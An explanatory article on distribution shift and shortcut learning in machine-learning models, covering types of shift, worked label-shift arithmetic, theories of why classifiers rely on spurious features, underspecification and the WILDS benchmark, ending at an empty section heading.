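# Distribution shift and changed task domains as causes of wrong and offensive predictions

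## What changes when a model is put to use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. During training, a learning procedure takes many examples, each an input with its correct answer, and adjusts the model until its outputs match the answers. If the patients, cameras, vocabulary or purpose then change, the outputs can go wrong, sometimes with no outward sign. The errors range from missed diagnoses to insulting text.

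The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up, advised by some of the chapter's authors, that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affected older men. The company had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood donated by students on a university campus as the healthy group. A classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into classes, could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, because the students differed from the patients in age, hormone levels, diet, drinking and exercise as well as in health. Real patients would not differ from healthy men of their own age in most of those ways. The usual corrections were unlikely to fix the data, and the company lost a good deal of money.

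### Training by average error

Near-perfect accuracy on those blood samples would have been perfectly genuine. To see why it would also have been worthless, it helps to look at what training does. Write x for an input, y for its correct answer and f(x) for the model's prediction. A loss function ℓ scores how bad the prediction is; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Given n training examples, the procedure searches for the model with the lowest average loss:

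(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Developers want to minimise a model's risk, which is its expected loss over all the cases it might meet. They instead minimise its average loss over the training examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk. As Michel (2021) explains in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, this substitution assumes that the training examples and everything the model sees later come from one fixed distribution.

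To check that a model has not merely memorised its training data, developers hold back part of the data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-back part. A good score shows that the model has learned something that carries over to new cases from the same source. For the start-up, those new cases were more students and more patients, so a larger held-out set would only have given a more precise estimate of the same irrelevant accuracy.

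High average accuracy can also hide failures on rare inputs. Suppose one training image in a thousand shows a road at night, and a model gets all of those wrong and everything else right. Its held-out accuracy is 99.9%, but in a fleet of cars where 30% of the images come from night driving, its accuracy is 70%. Training puts little pressure on the model to correct this fault, since the night images can add at most 0.001 to the average loss. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) states formally that training minimises risk on the distribution the training data came from and does not optimise it for the one where the model will be used.

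Piratla's *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) cites tests by Awasthi and colleagues in which leading speech recognition systems had a word error rate of 4% on American-accented English and between 11% and 55% on Indian-accented English. On a test set made up mainly of American speakers, the measured error rate would be close to 4%. Held-out scores can also miss differences between models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers work by Reizinger and colleagues showing that language models with equal test loss can, after further training, behave very differently on real tasks.

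### Four kinds of shift

Let p₀(x, y) be the training distribution: the probability with which each pairing of input and correct answer occurs in the training data. Let p∗(x, y) be the deployment distribution, the same thing for the data the model meets in use. Distribution shift means that the two differ. Either one splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y∣x) = p(y) p(x∣y)

Here p(x) is how often an input x occurs, and p(y∣x) is how probable each answer y is given that input. Likewise, p(y) is how often an answer occurs, and p(x∣y) is how probable each input is given that answer. The standard types of distribution shift are named according to which of these factors changes.

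In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the correct answer for a given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images, once rare, become common, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

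Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. For example, influenza is more common in January than in July, but the people who have it run a fever in both months. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends assuming label shift when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the answer.

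Concept shift means that the correct answer for the same input changes. Americans in different regions have different names for a soft drink, so the right label for the same glass depends on the state. The correct answer can also change over time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* gives the example of a language model trained on data from before 2023, which may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for.

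Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of the groups in the data but not the groups themselves. For example, the training text may be 90% American English and 10% British English, while the model's users are split evenly between the two. Michel writes this as a mixture of K groups, each with its own distribution pₖ, whose weights change from αₖ to βₖ.

| Kind of shift | Training distribution | Deployment distribution |
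|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p₀(x) p₀(y∣x) | p∗(x) p₀(y∣x) |
| Label | p₀(y) p₀(x∣y) | p∗(y) p₀(x∣y) |
| Concept | p₀(x) p₀(y∣x) | p₀(x) p∗(y∣x) |
| Subpopulation | Σ αₖ pₖ(x, y) | Σ βₖ pₖ(x, y) |

Covariate shift leaves the right answer to every input unchanged, so it would not harm a model that had learned all the right answers. It can cause errors because models learn from finite data and learn rare inputs badly. Piratla adds that a model may have relied on features that only happened to accompany the answer in training, which the literature calls shortcuts.

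Concept shift is a change in p(y∣x), the probability of each answer given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, describes it as perhaps the hardest of these changes to adapt to, because p(y∣x) is what a model tries to estimate. It is also the hardest to notice. In an experiment in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns models for tabular data, the researchers left the inputs of a test batch alone and scrambled which label went with which class. Accuracy collapsed, but their shift detector, which uses only the inputs, stayed at its baseline on every dataset except one, where the sampling had slightly disturbed the inputs. When the researchers changed the proportions of the classes instead, the detector responded wherever the inputs changed substantially. These results are expected because p(x)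 is the sum of p(y) p(x∣y) over all answers, so a change in p(y) generally shows up in the inputs, while a change in p(y∣x) alone cannot.

In an extreme case, everyone might start calling cats dogs and dogs cats. The photographs would look exactly as before, so no method could detect the change without new labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift* concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the training distribution relates to the one encountered in use. Any claim that a model withstands distribution shift therefore applies only to particular shifts, which should be specified.

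Theorists have tried to say how much damage a given shift can do. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, start from a bound that Zhao and colleagues proved in 2019 for problems with two classes. In words:

error in deployment ≤ error in training + distance between p₀(x) and p∗(x) + disagreement between the old and new correct answers

The last term averages the disagreement over either the old inputs or the new ones, whichever gives the smaller figure. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so a large shift allows a large error but does not guarantee one. Chen and Xia found a flaw in the last term, which compares the old and new answers to the same input even though some inputs never occurred in training. If a model learned from photographs and now receives cartoons, the training distribution does not define a correct answer for a cartoon, so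 the term can take any value. They instead match the new inputs with old ones, mostly close neighbours, and compare the answers within each pair. One can estimate the result from labelled samples, but must first decide what counts as close.

Real changes seldom fit a single category in the table. A hospital that buys a model from another hospital may have a different scanner and also fewer sick patients. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a joint form that arises when one follows the other. Subpopulation shift also overlaps with the other definitions. If more of a food-ordering system's users are British, the mix of people using the word "chips" changes, and so does the dish most of them mean by it.

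### A worked case of label shift

Suppose 90% of ill people test positive on a medical test (its sensitivity) and 95% of healthy people test negative (its specificity). Both rates describe p(x∣y), the probability of a test result given the person's condition. Under label shift, they stay fixed while the prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease, changes.

Suppose a specialist clinic tests 10,000 people, of whom 20% are ill. Of the 2,000 ill people, 1,800 test positive. Of the 8,000 healthy people, 400 (5%) also test positive. So 1,800 of the 2,200 positive results, or 82%, are correct.

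Now the same test goes to 10,000 members of the general public, of whom 1% are ill. Of the 100 ill people, 90 test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 do. There are 585 positive results, and 90 / 585 = 15% of them are right. With π for the prevalence, the general formula is

share of positives that are right = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

The test works as well as before, and its overall accuracy has even risen, from 94% to just under 95%, because healthy people are easier for it to classify and now make up a larger share of those tested. The accuracy figure therefore hides the fact that most people who test positive are now healthy, whereas in the clinic most were ill. A model that still reports the 82% probability of illness it learned in the clinic for each positive result now overstates that probability more than fivefold.

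Label shift is relatively easy to correct, because one can often estimate the new prevalence from the test results. If 5.85% of the public test positive, then solving 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.0585 gives a prevalence π of 1%, and the corrected figure of 15% follows without any confirmed diagnoses. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes the general method for any number of classes. The method needs a large sample. Among 200 people, one would expect about 12 positives; if chance produced 15, the estimated prevalence would be near 3%.

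The correction also needs the assumption to be true. *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (2025) gives a plausible example, in which prevention makes an infection rarer but doesn't change its clinical course in those who catch it. The assumption would fail if the public screening mostly found early, mild disease that the test picks up less often. Sensitivity would then be lower than the 90% used in the correction.

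### When the task changes as well

So far, only the data have changed, while the model's use has stayed the same. A model's task domain also includes whose data it receives, the question it is used to answer and what people do with the answer. Michel formally defines a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and a probability distribution over the two. This definition is enough to train a model, but it leaves out how the answer is used.

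A new population is the most familiar change of task domain, and it usually appears as one of the shifts in the table. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads but imported to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ, and a hospital robot that used to deal with staff and now deals with patients.

The question put to a model can change while its inputs stay the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a system built to tell cats from dogs that must now tell white animals from black ones. The photographs are identical but the old labels are useless, so the main option is to collect new labels and train from scratch. Formally this is concept shift, though the change is in what someone wants to know rather than in the world. Hodge and colleagues' other hospital robot is an intermediate case. It delivers medicines in the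 same building where the first robot cleans, but because its function differs, so does the distribution of what it encounters. A safety test of the cleaning robot would not cover the delivery robot, even in the same corridors.

The least visible change is a new use for the same output. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers. This might describe past borrowers quite accurately. But if the lender starts granting loans based on this pattern, applicants will notice and buy Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy. Acting on the model's predictions then causes a distribution shift that makes them unreliable.

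A new use can make a model unfit even when the data do not shift. In the screening example, positive results that are right 15% of the time may be good enough to choose who gets a second test, but they would be far too unreliable to justify surgery. Comparing p₀ with p∗ would not reveal this difference, because both distributions are the same in the two cases.

### How the problem entered AI safety

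Statisticians had studied covariate shift for years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed robustness to changed data as one of five research problems about accidents. The paper defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It includes changed data because a system may do harm even when its designer has given it exactly the right objective.

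"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) warned that a system given unfamiliar data may perform badly and also "wrongly assume" that it is performing well. The researchers had seen this in their own work on speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did very poorly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in the wrong transcription. Such errors, they wrote, "can be harmful or offensive". A classifier might give a wrong diagnosis with so much confidence that nobody passes the case to a doctor, or a language model might produce offensive text while rating it as unproblematic. A system managing a power grid might overload it after misjudging how much power a region needs. They also worried that safeguards that are themselves trained models, such as a check on whether a vehicle's route is clear, could fail silently on the same unfamiliar data as the systems they protect.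 Only the speech recognition failures had been observed, and the other examples were conjectures at the time.

From this they drew two requirements for the typical case, in which developers have plenty of labelled data in training and little or none in deployment. A model should often perform well on p∗, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A model can meet the second requirement even on data that look nothing like the training data, where it may be unable to predict accurately but would still be correct to give a high estimate of its own error.

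Amodei and colleagues were sceptical of methods that assume covariate shift, a strong assumption that nobody can test without labels from deployment, so that when it is false the failure goes unnoticed. They wrote that most systems came with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which the system performs well only if the training and deployment distributions are identical, a condition that is rare and difficult to check. Their criticism is persuasive, but their two requirements, that a model perform well after a shift and that it recognise when it is performing badly, can each be met only for some shifts. If the names "cat" and "dog" were swapped after training, a model that sees only photographs would mislabel the animals and have no way of detecting the change. They dealt with attackers separately, under security, which is a useful distinction because nightfall changes what a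 camera sees without anyone choosing the change to fool the model, whereas an adversary looks for a change that will.

Ten years on, even very large models are still bounded by their training data and can still make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also asks whether a system's objectives, and not only its abilities, carry over to new conditions, since a system that competently pursued the wrong objective could do more damage than one that merely failed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that AI agents, which take actions rather than only give answers, can alter the environment they work in, and that the interfaces of the software tools they rely on change over time.

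## How models come to rely on shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that only happens to accompany the answer in training. It can be as simple as a scanner's imprint on a medical image. The usual example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so the ground is a clue to the label, although it has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow.

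Suppose a training set holds photographs of 500 cows and 500 camels, with 450 cows on grass, 50 cows on sand, 450 camels on sand and 50 camels on grass. A classifier that used only the ground would label 900 of the 1,000 photographs correctly and score about 90% on held-out photographs from the same source. If every cow in the test set stood on sand and every camel on grass, the same classifier would get every photograph wrong. A classifier that used only the animal's shape, the core feature here, would be right every time in both tests. Models trained in practice tend to fall between the two, and *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a drastic drop in accuracy when the backgrounds are swapped.

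The swap is a covariate shift because cows on sand used to be rare inputs and are now common, but their correct label is still "cow". But for a classifier that uses only the ground, it amounts to a complete concept shift, because grass used to go with "cow" and now goes with "camel". The damage a shift does therefore depends on which features the model learned to use.

A model could label every photograph in this training set by shape alone. Researchers have offered four explanations for why models use the ground anyway, each of which applies under different conditions.

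### When the core feature is only partly predictive

Suppose fog or a fence hides the animal's shape in one photograph out of ten. A classifier that used only shape would get the clear 90% right and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of 95%. If it used the ground to decide the obscured cases, it would get nine tenths of them right, and its accuracy would rise to 99%. Training that minimises average loss will therefore produce a classifier that uses the ground in those cases. When the backgrounds are swapped, that classifier gets all the obscured cases wrong and its accuracy falls to 90%, below the 95% it would have got by guessing on them.

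Many theoretical models of shortcut learning assume a noisy core feature of this kind. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that this explanation fails without the noise, because when shape completely determines the label, the most accurate classifier doesn't need to use the ground. Yet networks also rely on backgrounds in tasks where a person could label every image from the object alone.

### Simplicity bias

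Features that predict the label can differ in how hard they are to learn. Detecting green takes little more than averaging over pixels, while recognising a cow from any angle takes a complicated function. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, by gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how a small change in each weight would alter the average loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Networks trained this way tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias.

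LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that this happens in a small nonlinear network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are the same or different, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, which makes this core feature relatively hard to learn. The third number is the shortcut. It matches the label in all but a small share λ of the examples, and the network can read it directly.

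Training then goes through three phases. In a very short first phase, the network's two layers align, so that each unit's response to the shortcut moves the output toward the correct label for most examples. The weights on the shortcut then grow exponentially and overtake all the others. By the third phase, the network correctly classifies the majority examples, in which the shortcut matches the label, by a wide margin. Their loss is close to zero, learning slows, and the XOR rule stays suppressed. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority. An earlier proof showed that about the same number of examples is enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

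The theorem assumes an extreme correlation, in which the minority's share shrinks towards zero as d grows, so it does not imply that a network must fail when, say, a tenth of the cows stand on sand. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns XOR while keeping the shortcut in a separate group of units.

A condition for when the shortcut comes first appears in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026). It concerns a simplified regime in which a network behaves almost like a linear model. Early in training, the shortcut is learned faster than the core feature if

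βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature in the data, and α is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. With 90% agreement, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. With 50% agreement it is uninformative, and the condition cannot hold.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether models would still use a shortcut in a task where neither of these explanations applies. In their tasks the core feature predicts the label perfectly, a straight boundary is enough to separate the classes, and the shortcut agrees with the label only some of the time. They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

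score = a × shape + b × background

Suppose a classifier gives each image a score, where a positive score means "cow" and a negative one means "camel". Let shape be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let background be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier relies on the background as a shortcut to the extent that b, the weight it gives to background, differs from zero.

If gradient descent runs for long enough on separable data, it approaches the largest-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. This classifier has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on its correct side. With only four kinds of photograph (cow or camel, on grass or sand), those weights are a = 1 for the animal and b = 0 for the background. The classifier ignores the background however strong the correlation is, so this simplest version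 of the problem does not reproduce the reliance on shortcuts it was meant to explain.

It lacks variation in the core feature. Real cows differ, and some are hard to recognise. Nagarajan and colleagues found that on two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs of objects, the weights needed to separate the classes grew larger as they added training examples. They did not prove that this must happen, but suspected that it does because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. The large majority group, made up of cows on grass and camels on sand, will include some of these cases, while the small minority group may include none.

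Suppose a clear view of an animal gives a shape value of 1 (or −1 for a camel), and a few awkward poses in the majority group give only 0.2 (or −0.2). The minority group has only clear views. A classifier that used shape alone would need a = 5 to bring the awkward poses up to a score of 1. With a = 1.67 and b = 0.67, a cow in an awkward pose on grass scores 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1, and a clearly visible cow on sand scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. This second classifier has the larger margin because the overall size of its weights, √(a² + b²), is 1.8 instead of 5. It classifies every training photograph correctly, but a new photograph of a cow in an awkward pose on sand scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier labels it a camel.

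Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. In general the core feature consists of many numbers, each with its own weight. Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the smallest set of weights that separates all the training examples using the core feature alone, and ‖w_min‖ the size of the smallest set that separates just the minority group. With r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖, the informal version of their theorem gives these limits on the shortcut's weight:

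1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1

As the minority group shrinks to nothing, r tends to 0 and the lower limit rises to 1. Swapping a photograph's background then changes the background's contribution to the score from about +1 to about −1, so a training example with a margin of 1 ends up at about −1, on the wrong side of the boundary. When the two groups are of similar size, r is close to 1 and the upper limit falls to 0, so the classifier has to ignore the background.

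The theorem is much less informative between these extremes. At r = 0.25, it allows any b from 0 to 3. The researchers did not intend it as a precise estimate. The full version also requires the shortcut to be fairly strong, since a very faint background would need a large weight to be useful.

The researchers also saw the effect outside images, in a dataset of people's height, weight and habits used to predict their level of obesity. A largest-margin classifier trained on the original data was right on every test case and gave almost no weight to whether someone used public transport. The researchers then drew a biased training set in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The new classifier still had all the features that had made perfect prediction possible, but it was 99.5% accurate on test cases where public transport agreed with the label and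 57.2% accurate where it did not.

### Statistical skew

A second effect comes from how often each kind of example occurs. With the original four kinds of photograph, the largest-margin classifier ignores the background, but real training stops long before it reaches that classifier, so the effect still appears.

Let p be the share of examples in which the background agrees with the label. At the start, both weights are zero and every example has the same loss, so each has an equal say in the first step. All of them push a upwards. The agreeing examples push b upwards and the others push it down, so its net movement is proportional to

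p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

When p = 0.9, the first step changes b by 0.8 times the change in a. When p = 0.5, b stays at zero after that step.

Nagarajan and colleagues worked out what happens next for the exponential loss, under which an example that scores m on its correct side has loss e^(−m). The average loss for p = 0.9 is

0.9e^(−(a + b)) + 0.1e^(−(a − b))

The first term comes from photographs with the usual background and the second from those with the unusual one. If the steps are very small and t is the training time, the weights satisfy

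a + b = ln(1 + 1.8t)
a − b = ln(1 + 0.2t)

and solving for a and b gives these values:

| Training time t | Shape weight a | Background weight b | Ratio b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The background weight never shrinks. It levels off at ½ ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.10, where the pull from the few cows on sand balances the pull from the many cows on grass. The ratio falls only because the shape weight keeps growing, and that growth is logarithmic: the last halving in the table takes a thousand times as much training as everything before it. For the broader class of tasks, the researchers proved that the shortcut's contribution relative to the core feature's lies between constant multiples of

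ln[(1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p / (1 − p)] / ln t

Both expressions are zero at p = 0.5 and grow with p, so a stronger correlation takes longer to fade.

In this example, swapping the backgrounds alone would cause no errors, because a cow on sand scores a − b, which is positive from the first step onwards. But a cow on sand is closer to the boundary than a cow on grass, so a further change can push it across. If the sand is four times as vivid as in training, the cow scores 4.12 − 4 × 1.08 ≈ −0.2 at t = 100 and is labelled a camel. A mostly hidden cow with a shape value of 0.2 is also labelled a camel on ordinary sand, but would still be labelled correctly on grass.

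To test for this effect in neural networks, the researchers needed data with a statistical skew but no geometric one. They made two copies of each of 30,000 images of handwritten digits, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed, for a balanced control set of 60,000. To make the skewed set, they duplicated images from the agreeing half until it outnumbered the disagreeing half by ten to one, for a total of 330,000. Duplicates add no new cases for the classifier to separate, so both sets had the same geometry. The researchers then varied the strength of the shortcut in the test images and whether it agreed with the label. The network trained on the skewed set was less robust to these changes than the one trained on the balanced set, as was a larger network trained on skewed photograph data.

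The experiment is persuasive because the two training sets contained the same distinct images. However, even the network trained on the balanced set was not completely robust on the photographs. The researchers suspected causes specific to how neural networks learn, which their theory does not cover.

### What the linear theory leaves out

The proofs hold for linear classifiers on tasks that satisfy five conditions. The core feature must predict the label perfectly, and its distribution must not change. Within each class, the shortcut must be independent of the core feature, so that a cow's pose does not depend on where it stands. The shortcut must take only two values in training, and the classifier must receive the two features as separate numbers. Within those limits, Nagarajan and colleagues showed that a classifier with neither skew does not rely on the shortcut. They also showed that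 if any one of the conditions is broken, the classifier can fail in another way.

Real images routinely break the last condition because object and background share the same pixels. In one experiment, researchers drew a line through one colour channel of every training photograph, whatever its class, so the line carried no information about the label. When they made the line brighter in the test images, accuracy fell by at least 27 percentage points. That channel also held a faint copy of the picture, and they attribute the drop to the weights the network used to process the copy, which also picked up the line. When they removed the copy and left only the line, brightening it did not reduce accuracy.

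Another of their experiments used photographs of cats and dogs, nearly all tinted blue and about one in a thousand tinted green, with no link between the tint and the animal. When every test image was green, accuracy dropped by at least 20 points. By their account, the difference between the blue and green channels forms a usable picture of the animal in the blue photographs and a negative of it in the green ones. A network that relied on this difference would do well on almost all its training data. A developer who checked this dataset for objects or colours associated with one class would have found nothing wrong.

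A linear classifier also receives its features ready-made, while a deep network has to construct them. The XOR proof partly addresses this difference, but only for one small network and one kind of task. Nagarajan and colleagues concluded that no single mechanism accounts for shortcut learning even in the simplest tasks, so it is unclear whether a single remedy could work.

### Shortcuts in text classifiers

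Text classifiers can also rely on shortcuts. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) give the example of classifiers that use markers of dialect in place of more dependable linguistic features. They distinguish three ways in which such a correlation gets into a dataset. The label may generate the feature, as when people who have to write a false sentence use the word "never". A third factor may produce both, as when a forum has its own slang and unusually hostile members. Or the correlation may come from how someone selected the data, for instance by keeping only comments that users had reported.

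A correlation in the data does not prove that a trained model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a system to test for this and applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. First, a large language model generates surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. Statistical tests then select the patterns that correlate with a particular label, such as "never" with contradiction. Another language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops consistently, the classifier was using the pattern.

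Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. One of the strongest correlations was between contradiction and pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of contradiction were about ten times higher when this pattern was present, so someone looking only at the data would have strongly suspected that the models used it, but it had no confirmed effect on either model. Both models did use word overlap, and were more likely to predict "follows" when the two sentences shared many words. On a test set designed to make that cue misleading, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa 74%.

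Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on classifiers of film reviews, where the statistical tests again produced ten patterns for each of two datasets. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and the procedure counted none of them as a shortcut in use. They had expected this, because a sentiment classifier is supposed to respond to words of praise and blame. The result is harder to interpret than they suggest, because a classifier that relied on those words should have changed its output when they disappeared, unless the rewriting replaced them with words of the same sentiment, as it would have to do to keep the meaning. The test seems to measure dependence on a specific wording, and someone still has to decide whether that wording is a shortcut or part of the task.

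The edits are also imperfect. Of 100 accepted rewrites that the researchers checked, 94 kept the correct label. A rewrite can change other properties of a sentence, and the system removed all the patterns at once when several occurred together. The measured effects are therefore upper limits on what each pattern contributes.

### The effect of training settings

BERT and RoBERTa learned different shortcuts from the same examples. Training settings can also affect how much a model relies on shortcuts, even when the data and the network stay the same. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that high learning rates made models rely less on shortcuts across many datasets and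 types of network. In some of their training sets, as few as 2.5% of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

They trace the effect to confident errors on the few cows that stand on sand. Under the usual loss functions, an example that the model gets right with high confidence has almost no influence on the next training step, while one that it gets wrong with high confidence has close to the maximum influence. Large steps lead to more of these confident errors, which then push the weights away from relying on the background.

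The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects how much a model relies on shortcuts, but the findings conflict. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used artificial data with a simple shortcut and a complex core feature. Models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which follows the gradient on small random batches, relied heavily on the shortcut. Models trained with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, learned more of the core feature and reached higher test accuracy.

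*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) complicates this. It compares plain gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at a more even pace, on images of digits with one added pixel as the shortcut. Plain gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and simplicity bias favoured it, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. This may also explain the earlier result, since the shortcut in that artificial data was designed to be simple. Simplicity bias helps when the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, but a developer who does not know what the shortcuts are can't tell in advance whether it is.

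Weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training, has some support from theory and experiment as a way to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Nagarajan and colleagues suggested it against statistical skew because it makes training approach the largest-margin classifier much faster. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tested methods in which people mark the irrelevant parts of training images. On the more complex data, weight decay was among the settings that most affected reliance on shortcuts, and for several methods it mattered more than the number of images people had marked.

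### Underspecification

Training can produce models that behave differently after a shift, even when the data, the network and every setting are fixed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

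The cow and camel task is clearly underspecified if every cow in the data stands on grass and every camel on sand. Classifiers that use shape, the ground or a mixture of the two will then all score 100% on held-out photographs. If the backgrounds are swapped, the shape classifier still scores 100%, but the ground classifier scores 0%. Classifiers with equal held-out scores can also differ when the data is less extreme. In the example with p = 0.9, the classifiers at t = 100 and t = 1,000,000 both label every held-out photograph correctly, but only the one at t = 100 mistakes a cow on very vivid sand for a camel.

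D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use. The foggy photographs are a case of structural mismatch, because the classifier with the best held-out accuracy uses the ground. Any training procedure that succeeds in maximising held-out accuracy will find such a classifier, and more photographs of the same kind will not help. If the task were underspecified, a classifier that ignores the ground would score as well as any other. The pipeline might return that classifier, but the held-out score would not favour it over the others.

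The choice can then depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on images with added blur, pixelation and similar damage. They found the same pattern in models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs, models that classify skin conditions, and versions of BERT, where the seed affected how strongly the model relied on gender stereotypes.

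A developer who trains one model and checks only its held-out score has in effect picked at random from a set of models with the same score. To choose between them, the developer needs examples where the shortcut and the core feature point to different answers, such as the photographs of cows on sand.

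## What benchmarks show about accuracy on changed data

Many experiments on shortcuts use data that researchers altered, for example by tinting photographs or adding a pixel that indicates the correct label. These experiments show that a shortcut can make a model fail, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. To find out, researchers have built benchmarks of natural shifts. A benchmark is a standard dataset with fixed training and test sets, and in these benchmarks the two sets come from different places, times or people.

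### How WILDS is built

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists from the relevant fields to assemble the ten such datasets in *WILDS*. Each example is labeled with its domain, such as the hospital, camera or user it came from. The training and test data mix these domains in different proportions, as in the formula for subpopulation shift. In some datasets, the test domains have zero weight in training, so the model has never processed anything from them. Researchers call doing well in that case domain generalization.

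The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, has 455,954 small patches of lymph node slides from five hospitals. A model learns to recognise tumour tissue in patches from some of the hospitals and is tested on patches from another, where staff may stain and scan the slides differently. The wildlife dataset, iWildCam, has photographs of 182 species from 323 automatic cameras. The test photographs come from cameras whose backgrounds, angles and lighting are not in the training data. In a third dataset, a model predicts star ratings from the text of product reviews by new users. Its score is its accuracy for the user at the tenth percentile, so a model that is accurate for most users still scores poorly if it is inaccurate for a sizeable minority.

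Some of the gaps were large. When the task was to identify the use of a building or piece of land from satellite images, Koh and colleagues reported 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, which had far fewer images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined Camelyon17 models that were 95% accurate on patches from the training hospitals. On patches from the new hospital, the models' accuracy ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. These figures describe models from 2020 and 2021, but *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) still uses both datasets, along with a WILDS dataset of online comments.

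WILDS includes only shifts that substantially lowered accuracy. Koh and colleagues also tested object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations, and the prediction of ratings from Yelp reviews by new users and at later dates, but they left both out because accuracy hardly fell. WILDS therefore shows that natural shifts can seriously reduce accuracy, but it can't show how common such shifts are.

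### Accuracy on the line

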